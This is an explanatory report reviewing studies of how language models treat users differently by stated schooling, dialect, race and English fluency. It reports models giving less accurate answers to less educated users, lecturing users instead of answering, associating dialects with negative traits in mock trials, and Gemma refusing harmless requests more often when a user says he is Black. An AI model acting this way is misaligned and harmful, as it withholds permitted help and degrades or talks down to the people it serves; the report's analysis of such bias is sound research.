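People with little schooling don't usually describe themselves the way Jimmy does. A prompt asking for someone "very uneducated" can easily produce a caricature, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies may exaggerate the results. None of the biographies they print includes an income, and a poor cleaner in a large city may not resemble Jimmy or Alexei.

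The experiment also has far more questions than users. Asking 1,000 science questions gives a precise estimate of how Claude treats one Iranian biography, but little information about how it would treat another. When the team wrote two more biographies of less educated Iranians, Claude's SciQ score for them was about 80%, compared with 69% for the first. Both figures are far below the control, so the effect is real, but its size depends heavily on the wording of a single paragraph.

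The smaller gaps are less certain. Changing only the name in a biography from a man's to a woman's moved Claude's TruthfulQA score by up to 3.4 points, more than the gap between the educated and less educated Americans in the closely matched test. The researchers treat that as a sign of gender bias, which it may be. The study also counts a difference as significant if chance would produce one that large up to 10% of the time, and it reports no correction for making nearly 100 comparisons across its three main tables. Several of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, but Claude's losses of 10 points or more are much too large for that.

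The most obvious objection to testing with biographies is that hardly anyone introduces themselves before asking a science question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reply that ChatGPT's memory feature can store facts from earlier conversations and add them to later requests. They also cite a field test in which ChatGPT did worse when it had personal information about real users. This is a reasonable defence of testing details that users state about themselves. A user who once mentioned leaving school at twelve may not know that the model receives this fact again when they ask about their rent.

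Memory features are a weaker defence of these particular biographies, because they would more naturally store "left school at twelve" as a short note than as a paragraph of dialect about fishing. The experiment doesn't show whether a short note would have a smaller effect or the same one. Someone could test this by putting only the user's schooling in the prompt, in standard English.

The researchers also defend using generated biographies by reporting no systematic difference between these and human-written ones. But every human-written biography described a doctoral student, because the team could not find suitable ones by people with little schooling. The comparison therefore can't show whether the less educated biographies were realistic.

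The two kinds of biography sometimes gave different results even for educated users. With the generated biography of an educated American, Llama 3 scored 67.44% on SciQ. With the human-written ones, it scored 89.10% for a man and 90.20% for a woman, slightly above its score with no biography. This difference of more than 20 points is larger than any gap by education that Llama 3 showed in the closely matched test. GPT-4's and Claude's scores for educated Americans varied much less between the two kinds of biography, so the researchers' reply is more convincing for those models than for Llama 3.

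### Retests

Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of the MIT experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026. Some studies partly repeat it on older models, and others test newer models but measure something other than how accuracy varies with the user's education.

In June 2024, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff tried to reproduce Perez and colleagues' result, as reported in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024). They picked 750 questions by hand from five tests of reasoning and checked each for errors, because they had found many faulty questions in such tests. They put the questions to six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. The biographies of less educated users included Leroy Jackson of Memphis, whose schooling ended at third grade and who loves barbecue and blues, while those of educated users included Dr Linda Johnson, an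 acclaimed molecular biologist.

Both kinds of biography lowered average accuracy by about 1%, and neither change was significant. Answers to the less educated users were on average 0.1% more accurate than answers to the educated users. Vaugrante and colleagues concluded that they could not reproduce sandbagging.

This conflicts less with the MIT results than it seems to. Claude's large losses there were for foreign users. Leroy Jackson is American, and the closely matched American pair differed by only about 2 points. With 750 questions and accuracy of around 80%, chance could produce a gap of about 4 points in one model. Vaugrante and colleagues also told the models to write a final answer after a fixed marker, which may have discouraged refusals. Their result is good evidence against a large, general penalty for little schooling in the models of 2024, but it is compatible with a large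 penalty in one model for less educated foreigners.

Akpinar and colleagues come closest to a retest across model generations. They gave three Claude models questions from five factual tests, each preceded by a description of a user with a low, middle or high reading level. For a question about where a German biologist had studied, the user with the low reading level was a young student who liked learning about famous doctors, and the user with the high level was a researcher who studied the body's daily rhythms. The system prompt told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. In the team's first trials, this instruction had reduced the influence of user descriptions.

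Three of the 15 comparisons between the highest and lowest reading levels showed a significant difference, each time with worse results for the lowest level. Claude 3 Sonnet, from the same generation as Claude 3 Opus, had the largest gap. It answered 40.8% of biomedical questions correctly for advanced readers and 31.0% for the lowest level. The later Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one clear gap of about 5 points on a very hard science test, and differences of under 1.5 points on the other tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no significant gap and did slightly better for the lowest level on three of the five tests.

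The lowest reading level here usually suggests a child, and a model might reasonably simplify an answer for a child, though it shouldn't get facts wrong. These results may therefore not reflect how the models treat adults who left school early.

The same experiment also varied the asker's authority, and people who seemed less expert sometimes got more accurate answers. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 49.2% of the biomedical questions correctly for people with low authority, such as a school student preparing for a science fair, and 44.6% for established specialists. On the very hard science test, it did better for the specialists.

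Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less condescending than Claude 3 Sonnet. When Akpinar and colleagues described the user as someone who believes whatever they read, Claude 3 Sonnet often lectured the user on critical thinking instead of answering. Its score on a set of trivia questions fell from 87.6% with no description to 49.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lectured far less, and its score barely changed, from 92.8% to 92.3%. On more obscure facts, however, the newer model's score fell from 31.5% to 14.5%. It fell almost as far for users described as sceptical, so describing the user as gullible was not the main cause.

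For models released in 2025, the team reported only how descriptions of the user affected scores, not how reading level did. The descriptions were either matched to the question or picked at random. Random descriptions lowered Llama 4 Maverick's score on biomedical questions from 49.4% to 45.1%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 45.1% to 41.8%. On trivia, both models stayed within one point of their original scores. The older Claude 3 Sonnet had lost more than 20 points on each test. Irrelevant facts about the user affected the newer models much less, but could still lower their accuracy.

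So the MIT gaps would plausibly be smaller today, but no one has measured this. Haq and Saldías followed up on the MIT experiment with newer models, but they varied race and nationality instead of schooling.

Some studies from 2026 show that current models still react to facts about the user. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) put a personal detail, of the kind a memory feature might store, before 422 questions about dilemmas at work, in relationships and similar areas. They chose questions whose answers should not depend on who was asking. Another model labelled each step of the reasoning by the value it appealed to, such as preventing harm or getting a task done, and the team compared the sequence of labels with and without the detail. Meaningless additions, such as filler words, made no significant difference.

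Fang and colleagues found that personal details changed the reasoning of all four models they tested. The shift was 0.77 to 0.90 standard deviations for Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the kind of detail, and about half that for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Education had one of the weaker effects, much weaker than disability or being transgender. They also report that people found the affected answers less helpful. But the questions had no right answers, so the study can't show whether the models gave anyone with little schooling wrong information.

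A stored profile can also affect a model's answers to questions that have right answers. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave models profiles of advantaged and disadvantaged users before asking about other people's emotions, then sorted the models' mistakes by type. The share of mistakes in which the model had drawn on the irrelevant profile ranged from about 2% to 93%, depending on the model and profile. In most models, the share was higher for advantaged users.

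In the most recent of these tests, run in May 2026, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues put 50 harmless medical questions to five models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 4 31B (*Wrong with Confidence*, 2026). They asked the questions anonymously, as a patient, as a physician and as a pharmacology researcher. Stating any of the three identities made the answers about 45% longer. The team had planned to score how complete each answer was but measured only its length, so a patient may have received more useful detail than an anonymous user, or just more words.

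## Writing in a dialect, and saying which group you belong to

Jimmy's biography in the MIT experiment gave cues about him both in what it stated and in how it was written, and either kind could have lowered a model's accuracy. Other researchers have tested the two separately, by changing the dialect of a text without describing the writer, or by stating a fact about the writer in standard English.

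The facts they stated concerned race, nationality or dialect, never income. But dialect is still relevant to poverty, because people who speak stigmatised dialects tend to earn less. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence of this for African American English, and *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) cites similar evidence for Germany.

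### Native speakers rate the replies

For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collected informal messages by native speakers of ten varieties of English: standard American, standard British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. They sent about 50 messages in each variety to GPT-3.5 Turbo and some of them to GPT-4. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

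The messages were about everyday matters, such as the writer's news or places to visit. Under the system prompt, the model had to reply as the person who had received the message, so a Kenyan letter got the kind of reply a friend might send. The study therefore shows more about how the models talked to people than about whether they gave sound advice on something like an eviction.

The team then recruited about 14 native speakers of each variety through Prolific. Each read 12 messages in their own variety, along with replies they knew came from ChatGPT, and scored the replies for nine qualities on five-point scales. For stereotyping, demeaning content, condescension and comprehension, 1 meant "not at all", 3 meant "somewhat" and 5 meant "very much". Formality, warmth and friendliness had their own scales, such as "very cold" to "very warm". The form defined each quality. For condescension,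 raters had to consider whether the reply treated the recipient as less intelligent, inferior or less important.

Raters scored GPT-3.5's replies to the eight non-standard varieties worse on all four main measures than its replies to standard American and British English. The average scores were 19% higher for stereotyping, 25% higher for demeaning content, 15% higher for condescension and 9% lower for comprehension. For example, if replies to standard English averaged 1.4 out of 5 for demeaning content, a score 25% higher would be 1.75, which is still nearer to "not at all" than to "somewhat".

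All four gaps were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. An earlier draft of the paper gives slightly different figures because it included 14 raters whom the team later excluded for not knowing the variety well enough.

The results also varied between the eight varieties. Raters found the replies to Indian and Jamaican English the most demeaning and those to Irish and African American English the least, though replies to Irish English were among the most stereotyping. Replies to every non-standard variety except African American English scored higher for stereotyping than replies to standard English. This exception surprised the researchers, who wondered whether OpenAI had worked on that dialect in particular but had no evidence that it had. Replies to every non-standard variety scored higher for condescension, especially those to Jamaican and Singaporean English.

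However, raters found the replies to non-standard varieties about 10% more respectful than the replies to standard ones. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a reply in standard English may seem more respectful to people who speak another variety. This doesn't cancel out the other findings, because a formal reply can be both polite and condescending.

### Asking the model to imitate the user

An obvious remedy is to have the chatbot reply in the user's own dialect. Fleisig and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to match the sender's dialect, formality and tone. The table shows how the average ratings changed for the eight non-standard varieties.

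| Quality | GPT-3.5's ordinary replies, compared with its replies to standard English | GPT-3.5 imitating the user, compared with its ordinary replies | GPT-4 imitating the user, compared with GPT-3.5 imitating the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | 19% higher | 10% higher | 14% higher |
| Demeaning content | 25% higher | No significant change | 1% higher |
| Condescension | 15% higher | No significant change | No significant change |
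| Comprehension | 9% lower | 6% lower | 10% higher |

When GPT-3.5 imitated the writers' dialects, raters thought it understood the messages less well and stereotyped the writers more. They thought GPT-4 understood the messages better and was warmer and friendlier, but stereotyped the writers even more. One Singaporean rater described the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply as "slightly cringeworthy", and a speaker of African American English was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing the dialect. Others enjoyed the replies, and a Jamaican rater was "kind of impressed" by how much ChatGPT had understood.

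The paper's abstract reports an 18% increase in stereotyping for GPT-4, averaged across all ten varieties. For standard American and British English alone, the increase was 39%. When both models imitated the user, GPT-4 therefore had a smaller gap between standard and non-standard varieties than GPT-3.5 did, but only because speakers of standard English rated its replies much worse than GPT-3.5's.

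Raters never saw how GPT-4 replied when it wasn't asked to imitate anyone, which is how most of its users would have used it. The four headline gaps therefore apply only to GPT-3.5, and the study cannot show whether GPT-4's ordinary replies had similar gaps.

### What else could explain the ratings

The Berkeley study did not use matched prompts, so its messages differed in content as well as dialect. The American and British messages were Reddit posts from forums about particular cities. Most of the others were personal letters, but the African American messages came from Twitter and the Singaporean ones were texts. A reply to a letter about a cousin's wedding has more room for assumptions about the writer's life than a reply to a post about finding a flat, so some of the gap in stereotyping could come from the difference in content.

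The raters also differed by dialect. Only Jamaicans rated the replies to Jamaican English, and only Scots rated those to Scottish English. This makes sense because speakers of a dialect can recognise an insult to it that an outsider would miss. But groups may also use a five-point scale differently. The researchers could have checked for this by having each group rate some replies to standard English as well.

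The comparisons between individual varieties rest on little data. The team collected ratings for about 88 replies per variety, split among the three settings, with at most two raters for each reply. Raters from countries where Prolific does not operate, such as Kenya and Nigeria, had to be living abroad, so they may have little in common with poorer speakers of the same variety at home.

The study is reasonable evidence that GPT-3.5 talked down to people who wrote in non-standard English, but the size of the gap is uncertain. It is weaker evidence about poverty, because the researchers chose varieties of English by region and number of speakers, and people of every class speak each one.

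### Replying in standard English

Fleisig and colleagues also counted how often GPT-3.5's ordinary replies used features typical of each variety, such as "they be waking up" for a repeated action in African American English. Its replies to standard American English contained 78% as many of these features as the original messages. The figure was 72% for standard British English, 16% for Indian English and 3% for African American English. GPT-3.5 often used American spelling even when replying to British writers.

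More recent models also favor standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the first part of a tweet in African American English and a choice of two endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". All six models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, showed the same preference across 17,479 tweets. The preference was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody". Other researchers have found a similar preference in reward models.

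Whether this makes the help worse depends on the task. A tenant who writes in African American English to ask about an eviction loses nothing if the answer is in standard English, and the Berkeley ratings suggest that an answer imitating the dialect would be less welcome. But if the tenant asks a chatbot to finish a message to a neighbour and it switches to standard English without asking, the message no longer sounds like the tenant.

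The same researchers asked the models to label each tweet as positive, negative or neutral, both in African American English and in a standard-English translation. Depending on the model, the two versions got different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs. Some of the disagreement may come from the translations, which Gemini 3 Flash wrote, although three native speakers who checked a sample mostly judged the meanings to be the same. Misreading tone could affect any request, because a model that labels an angry complaint as neutral may also misjudge what the writer needs.

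### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann and colleagues studied what models associate with people who use African American English. They adapted an older method, in which listeners hear the same person or message in two dialects and describe the speaker. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations of them into standard English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. They also ran the test with unrelated tweets in each dialect, because people who use different dialects often write about different things.

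The team tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When the prompt named African Americans, the adjectives GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with them were all favourable, such as "brilliant". When the prompt contained only the dialect, the strongest associations were all unfavourable, such as "lazy". Since 1933, psychologists have run a series of studies asking Americans to choose adjectives for African Americans. The models' associations with the dialect were more negative than those recorded in any of these studies.

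Many of the associations concerned class as well as race. The models linked the dialect most with occupations such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with occupations such as professor, psychologist and economist. They also associated its speakers with lower intelligence.

Hofmann and colleagues then gave the models hypothetical criminal trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they favoured death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English tweets and 22.8% with standard English ones. No court would decide a case this way, but the experiment shows that the associations can affect the models' decisions as well as their descriptions.

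The team also tested the models on randomly corrupted text and on Appalachian English, and concluded that a general bias against errors or dialects could not explain the results.

Training with human feedback seems to have made models describe African Americans more favourably only when the prompt named them. The team scored the models' adjectives from −2 for very unfavourable to 2 for very favourable. When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, which did. When the prompt contained only the dialect, the average barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03.

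Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, repeated the test with ten models that have downloadable weights, using adjectives that matter to landlords, neighbours and roommates. For each adjective they computed

*q* = score(adjective | dialect) − score(adjective | standard American English),

where the score is the logarithm of the adjective's probability, adjusted for its length. A positive *q* for "risky" means that the model associates the word more with the dialect. All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin generally fared worst.

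Abdullah and Orji also included Nigerian Standard English, the variety used by educated Nigerians and in official settings. The models rated its speakers more favourably than speakers of standard American English when screening tenants, but less favourably for closer relationships, such as a roommate. The large difference between two varieties from the same country suggests that models respond to prestige as well as to nationality or race, which makes this study more relevant to class than most research on dialect. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, so they may not reflect how Nigerians write, even though two native speakers checked them.

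### When the prompt names the dialect

In the German study, Bui and colleagues found that writers fared worse when the models were told they used a dialect than when the models were shown text in that dialect. Hofmann's results might suggest the reverse, that people are better off stating their group than revealing it through dialect, but in the German study the stated fact was the dialect itself. Bui and colleagues compared standard German with seven regional dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, in ten models. In some prompts they showed the model a Wikipedia passage in dialect and its translation. In others they said only that one writer used a dialect and the other standard German. The models then had to assign adjectives to the two writers, or decide which of them suited which job.

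GPT-5 Mini, the newest model in the study, always associated the dialect passages with words such as "uneducated" and the standard ones with words such as "scholarly". It also steered dialect writers towards jobs requiring less education about 95% of the time. Across all the models, naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing text written in it. In the decision tasks, the difference between naming and showing was significant in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming was worse in 88% of them.

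These figures probably overstate the bias a lone user would face, because the models had to choose between two people. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that comparing texts side by side can increase dialect bias. But random errors in standard German generally produced less bias than dialect did, so the models were not simply treating dialect as bad spelling.

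Bui and colleagues point out that developers have focused on racism and sexism and largely overlooked dialect. That could explain why stating a race drew praise while stating a dialect drew stereotypes. Developers may have overlooked class too. If so, models could treat a user who mentions being poor more like the Bavarian than like the African American in these experiments, though neither study tested this.

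### From judging a speaker to helping a user

In the experiments by Hofmann, Abdullah and Bui and their colleagues, a model describes or makes decisions about someone other than the user. If a landlord or employer uses a model to sort applicants, a person can be denied a home or a job because of its judgement. But a tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction wants to know about the law, and the model's associations do harm only if they change the answer.

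A model's associations with a dialect could make its help worse, for example if it treated a tenant's account of what they owe as unreliable. But a model might associate the tenant's dialect with laziness and still explain the law correctly. To find out which happens, researchers have to compare the answers users get.

### Stating race and getting an answer

Haq and Saldías compared stated race and dialect by having models complete Wikipedia sentences for the user. The sentences were about gender, race, religion or politics, and one began "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". They collected over 24,000 responses from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B, two fairly small models with downloadable weights.

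In three conditions, the user stated an identity before the instruction. One version began "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this." The other two replaced "Black" with "White" or "Singaporean". In the other three conditions, the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English.

Qwen attempted every sentence in every condition, so all the findings on refusals come from Gemma. The table shows how many of the 2,201 prompts in each condition Gemma refused. In its soft refusals, Gemma typically asked for the full prompt.

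| How the user wrote | Soft refusals | Hard refusals | Total as share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated that he was Black | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| Stated that he was White | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| Stated that he was Singaporean | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| African American English, no biography | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| Standard English, no biography | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
| Singlish, no biography | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |

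The comparison between stated races is the most informative because only one word changed. Gemma refused 182 more times when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White. The difference is 8.3 percentage points, or 7.5 points in the researchers' statistical model, which accounts for some sentences being more likely to draw refusals than others. With over 2,000 sentences per condition, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

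Gemma refused the Singaporean user slightly less often than the White one, so this was not a general penalty for belonging to a minority. It also treated the Black user differently when it did answer. It gave him one sentence about anarchism in Algeria, then offered to say more and wished him luck with his "sales work". It left out these pleasantries for the White and Singaporean users, although both had given the same job.

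The paper's main claim about dialect is harder to accept. Haq and Saldías conclude that users do better by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it, and that dialect brings refusals close to zero. But the dialect prompts also leave out the biography that the stated-identity prompts include, and plain standard English without a biography had nearly the same effect. Gemma gave 95 soft refusals to plain standard English and 116 to African American English, so dialect did not reduce refusals in that comparison, and the small increase could easily be due to chance.

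The researchers' statistical model hides this because its dialect variable also covers the plain standard-English prompts. The large drop in refusals that it attributes to dialect comes partly from removing the sentence "I'm White Male and a Sales Executive". To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a biography that mentioned the job but not race, and a dialect prompt that also stated race.

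Singlish is the exception, with only 16 soft refusals compared with 95 for plain standard English. But this result depends on one line, "Eh, I need help with this leh", followed by a request for a short answer. Its wording may have made the task clearer for reasons unrelated to Singapore. The line in African American English includes the phrase "hit with a me", which looks like a typing mistake. The researchers wrote both lines with help from a language model and checked them against linguists' descriptions instead of asking native speakers to write them. The sentence to be completed stayed in standard English.

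Haq and Saldías's results offer little support for their further suggestion that dialect gets past a model's safety filters. All the prompts were harmless fragments of encyclopedia sentences, so the study did not test whether dialect changes how a model handles dangerous requests. Gemma openly refused only three prompts in African American English and five in plain standard English. The completions for dialect users were slightly more negative in tone, but the groups differed by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

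The study provides evidence of unfairness in one model. A user who says he is Black has to repeat or explain an ordinary request more often than one who says he is White. As with the MIT biographies, the most realistic source of such a statement is a memory feature. The task was artificial, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in everyday use.

This seems to conflict with Hofmann's finding that stating race drew favourable descriptions, but both results could come from training that makes a model cautious whenever race comes up. Such a model might praise African Americans as a group and still hesitate over a request from someone who says he is African American. This is only a guess, since Haq and Saldías did not examine how Google trained Gemma.

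### Dialect in requests for advice

Tonneau and colleagues tested requests for health, salary and legal advice, which are closer to the tenant's situation. GPT-5.2 recognised the user as Black 99% of the time when a stored note stated the user's race, but only 10% of the time from dialect. The two cues also changed the advice differently. Across all the models and tasks, the effects of dialect on individual answers correlated with the effects of other cues for Black users at about 0.49 on average. The effects of names and stated race correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.84.

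Dialect also often reversed the apparent bias. In six of the nine combinations of model and task, the racial group that got the more favourable answer when dialect signalled race was not the group favoured under most of the other cues. When giving legal advice, for example, GPT-5.2 was more likely to tell Black users that the law was on their side with some cues and less likely with others. Users were not consistently penalised for writing in dialect or helped by stating their race.

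Simpler writing did not always lead to worse advice either. GPT-5.2 recommended slightly higher salaries when the prompt was easier to read, by about $254 for each school grade of reading difficulty, though this is tiny beside a software engineer's pay.

These tests measure help better than adjectives or half-finished sentences do, but they miss most of what the Berkeley raters noticed. The models could reply only with "yes", "no" or a number, so the tests couldn't show whether they would be condescending or omit a useful detail. GPT-5 nano translated the requests into African American English, and although a native speaker reviewed them, they may still differ from what someone who needs advice would type.

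## Spelling mistakes and weak English in everyday requests

Most of the dialect experiments asked models for a friendly letter, an adjective, a number or the end of a sentence. In everyday use, people more often ask for a piece of writing or an explanation, and many make mistakes in their English. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) examines which of these mistakes lead to worse answers. It studies prompt fluency, which covers spelling, grammar, vocabulary and organisation.

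### Turning real requests into weaker English

Zhou and colleagues needed many versions of the same request that differed only in the quality of the writing. They took Chinese requests for help with writing tasks from two public collections of chatbot conversations. The tasks were personal messages, summaries and arguments, editing, translation and fiction. One model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, translated each request into good English as a reference. Another, Qwen3-32B, then translated the Chinese again, imitating writers with set levels of English skill.

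The levels came from a rubric for marking essays by people learning English. It gives a score from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on each of five dimensions:

- Content: how relevant the ideas are and how fully the writer develops them.
- Organisation: whether the ideas come in a logical order.
- Vocabulary: the range of words and how well the writer chooses them.
- Language use: grammar and sentence construction.
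- Mechanics: spelling, punctuation, capital letters and layout.

The team planned to make 14 translations of each request. Four had the same level in every dimension. The other ten had random mixtures of levels, so one might combine a wide vocabulary with terrible spelling. After discarding faulty output, the team had 190,911 variants, a dataset it calls FABLE.

One request is for a 120-word email that introduces Chinese food to a foreign friend and recommends a dish. The weakest version begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate, send email". In the best version, the friend "has sent an email inquiring about relevant information". The weak version is clumsy, but a human reader would easily understand it.

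The team gave 5,000 of the variants to 34 models with downloadable weights, from Qwen3.5-0.8B to Llama 3.3 70B. An LLM judge scored the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5. The team showed the judge the good reference translation instead of the prompt the model had received, so it scored how well each answer served what the user had meant and could not mark an answer down just because the request contained mistakes.

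### What carries over into the answer

A rule-based checker found no consistent rise in spelling or grammar errors in the models' responses when the prompt was written in weaker English. A tenant who misspells words when asking for help with a letter to the landlord will probably still get a correctly spelled letter.

Other weaknesses did carry over into the answers. Prompts with thinner content, poorer organisation or a narrower vocabulary tended to get answers that scored lower for writing skill. In a writing task, the answer is often the text the user will send. Someone who asks for help because they find it hard to organise their case gets little help from a letter that repeats their muddled order. Plainer words are less of a problem, and some users will prefer them.

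The evidence for this mirroring comes from only three models, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, none of which was among the 34. The same analysis linked better grammar and spelling in the prompt to less skilful answers. This is probably because the five scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and not because good spelling makes answers worse.

### How much the quality changes

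To estimate the effect on quality, Zhou and colleagues fitted an equation to the answers of all 34 models:

quality = *a* + *b*₁ × content + *b*₂ × vocabulary + *b*₃ × language use + *b*₄ × mechanics + *b*₅ × log₁₀(model size) + adjustments.

The analysis adjusts for the model's family and the lengths of the prompt and answer. The team left out organisation because its scores overlapped too much with the others. Each extra point in a prompt's score went with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, depending on the dimension. Content and mechanics had the strongest effects, so misspelling seems to make answers worse even though the models don't reproduce it.

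Improving a prompt from worst (1) to best (4) on one dimension goes with a gain of 0.12 to 0.42 points (three steps of 0.04 to 0.14 each). A model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher, so the gain that goes with the better prompt is between a little over half and twice as large. Even 0.42 points is less than half the distance between an answer the judge rates "average" and one it rates "good".

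Multiplying the largest figure by four or five, which gives a loss of nearly two points, is not a sound estimate of the effect of a thoroughly weak prompt, because only one dimension has an effect as large as 0.14. The equation also assumes that each weakness does the same damage whatever else is wrong with the prompt, but a model that has already misunderstood a request because of its spelling may not do much worse because of a poor choice of words. A better estimate of the total would come from directly comparing the answers to FABLE prompts that are weak in every dimension with the answers to those that are strong in every dimension.

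### How much is missing information

The content score is the biggest obstacle to interpreting these results as unfairness. Qwen3-32B had to write requests with vague or insufficient ideas for a score of 1, and with specific, relevant details for a score of 4. A low-content version may therefore leave out things the user wanted, and the judge, with the full reference available, will notice that the answer lacks them. A human assistant would also do worse with such a request.

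To check for lost meaning, Zhou and colleagues had people compare 100 of the translations with the originals, and the average rating for preserving meaning was 4.13 out of 5. The ratings had little to do with the level of content requested, but 100 translations are too few to rule out a moderate link. The effect of mechanics is better evidence that models give weak writers worse help, because a misspelled request usually still contains the facts.

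A separate analysis used pairs of Chinese requests that asked for nearly the same thing but were translated at different levels of fluency. Requests with better content, vocabulary and mechanics still got better answers. Organisation made almost no difference, and requests with better grammar got worse answers. Among requests for fiction, those with richer vocabulary also got worse answers. Overall, the link between better writing and better answers is fairly consistent, but the ranking of the dimensions is uncertain.

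The judge also adds uncertainty. Its scores correlated at 0.55 with the average of two people's scores on 100 answers. Random errors by the judge would mostly make the gap harder to detect. But if it rates polished prose higher than people do, it could exaggerate the harm from answers that mirror a user's plain style.

FABLE also imitates writing by people whose first language is Chinese, not by poorer native speakers. The result for mechanics is the most likely to apply to both groups, since people in either group may misspell words. The study did not include closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

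### Prompts from real second-language writers

*Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) collected 12,519 prompts from 124 people with different first languages. Each participant saw a task and the answer the model was supposed to give, then wrote a prompt to elicit that answer. The team sent the prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen1.5 7B, which have all since been replaced by newer models.

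On tasks with a right answer, the models were more accurate for native English speakers, by about one percentage point at most. GPT-4o, for example, was 94% accurate for native speakers and 93% for everyone else. The difference was statistically significant for three of the five models.

In another task, participants wrote food reviews to match a given rating, and the model had to guess the rating. GPT-4o guessed correctly for 84% of non-native speakers' reviews and 77% of native speakers' reviews. The models often read native speakers' reviews as more positive than intended. Results on tasks such as paraphrasing and writing articles varied, but they also slightly favoured non-native speakers overall.

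A much larger gap appeared when the system prompt told the model to respond as if to a non-native speaker. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy for non-native writers fell from 87% to 63%, partly because it answered some English questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian. Accuracy also fell to 63% when the researchers gave the same instruction for native speakers' prompts, but stayed at 87% when they described the non-native writers as native, so the label must have caused the drop. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed. As with the German dialects, telling the model about the writer could do more harm than the writing itself.

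Real people wrote these prompts, so the small gaps are more believable than most results from imitations. But most participants rated their English at one of the top two of the six levels on the European scale. Reusens and colleagues show that fluent second-language writers lose little, but they provide almost no evidence about people who struggle to write English.

### Second-language style and typing errors together

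*Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests far weaker English. The team used a rule-based program to rewrite test questions in beginner-level English, with features such as missing articles and altered word order. The program used different rules for each of eight first languages. The team then added typing errors to both the original and rewritten questions, at rates of about one, four or seven per ten words.

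The errors came from a tool that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built for *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. It imitates typing mistakes made on a real keyboard and does not change numbers. The tenant's message about the "evicton notice" has three misspelled words out of 32, which is close to the lowest rate.

The table shows the percentage of school maths questions each model answered correctly. The last two columns show results for the least and most damaging second-language styles, without typing errors.

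| Model | Original | 10% typing errors | 70% typing errors | French-style English | Arabic-style English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 95.5 | 91.0 | 87.4 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 94.1 | 88.9 | 85.7 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.2 | 85.1 | 68.1 | 75.1 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 74.2 | 58.1 | 65.5 | 54.5 |

At the tenant's rate of misspelling, GPT-5.2 lost only 1.3 percentage points. It lost 9 to 25 points on the second-language rewrites, which would be alarming if the questions had stayed the same, but many had changed. Members of the team compared a sample with the originals and judged that only 60% to 73% kept both the meaning and the key information, depending on the first language.

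The results across models also suggest that the rewriting removed something no model could restore. All four models scored 22 to 27 points lower on Arabic-style English, although they differ greatly in ability. If broken grammar were the main obstacle, the stronger models should have lost fewer points. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of discrimination against second-language speakers.

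When Spanish-style English and typing errors occurred together, the losses in maths roughly added up. GPT-5.2's score fell by 24.2 points with Spanish-style English alone and by 5.8 with the heaviest typing errors alone. With both, it fell by 31.3, close to the sum of 30.0. An audit that tests spelling and grammar separately would therefore understate the loss for someone who has trouble with both.

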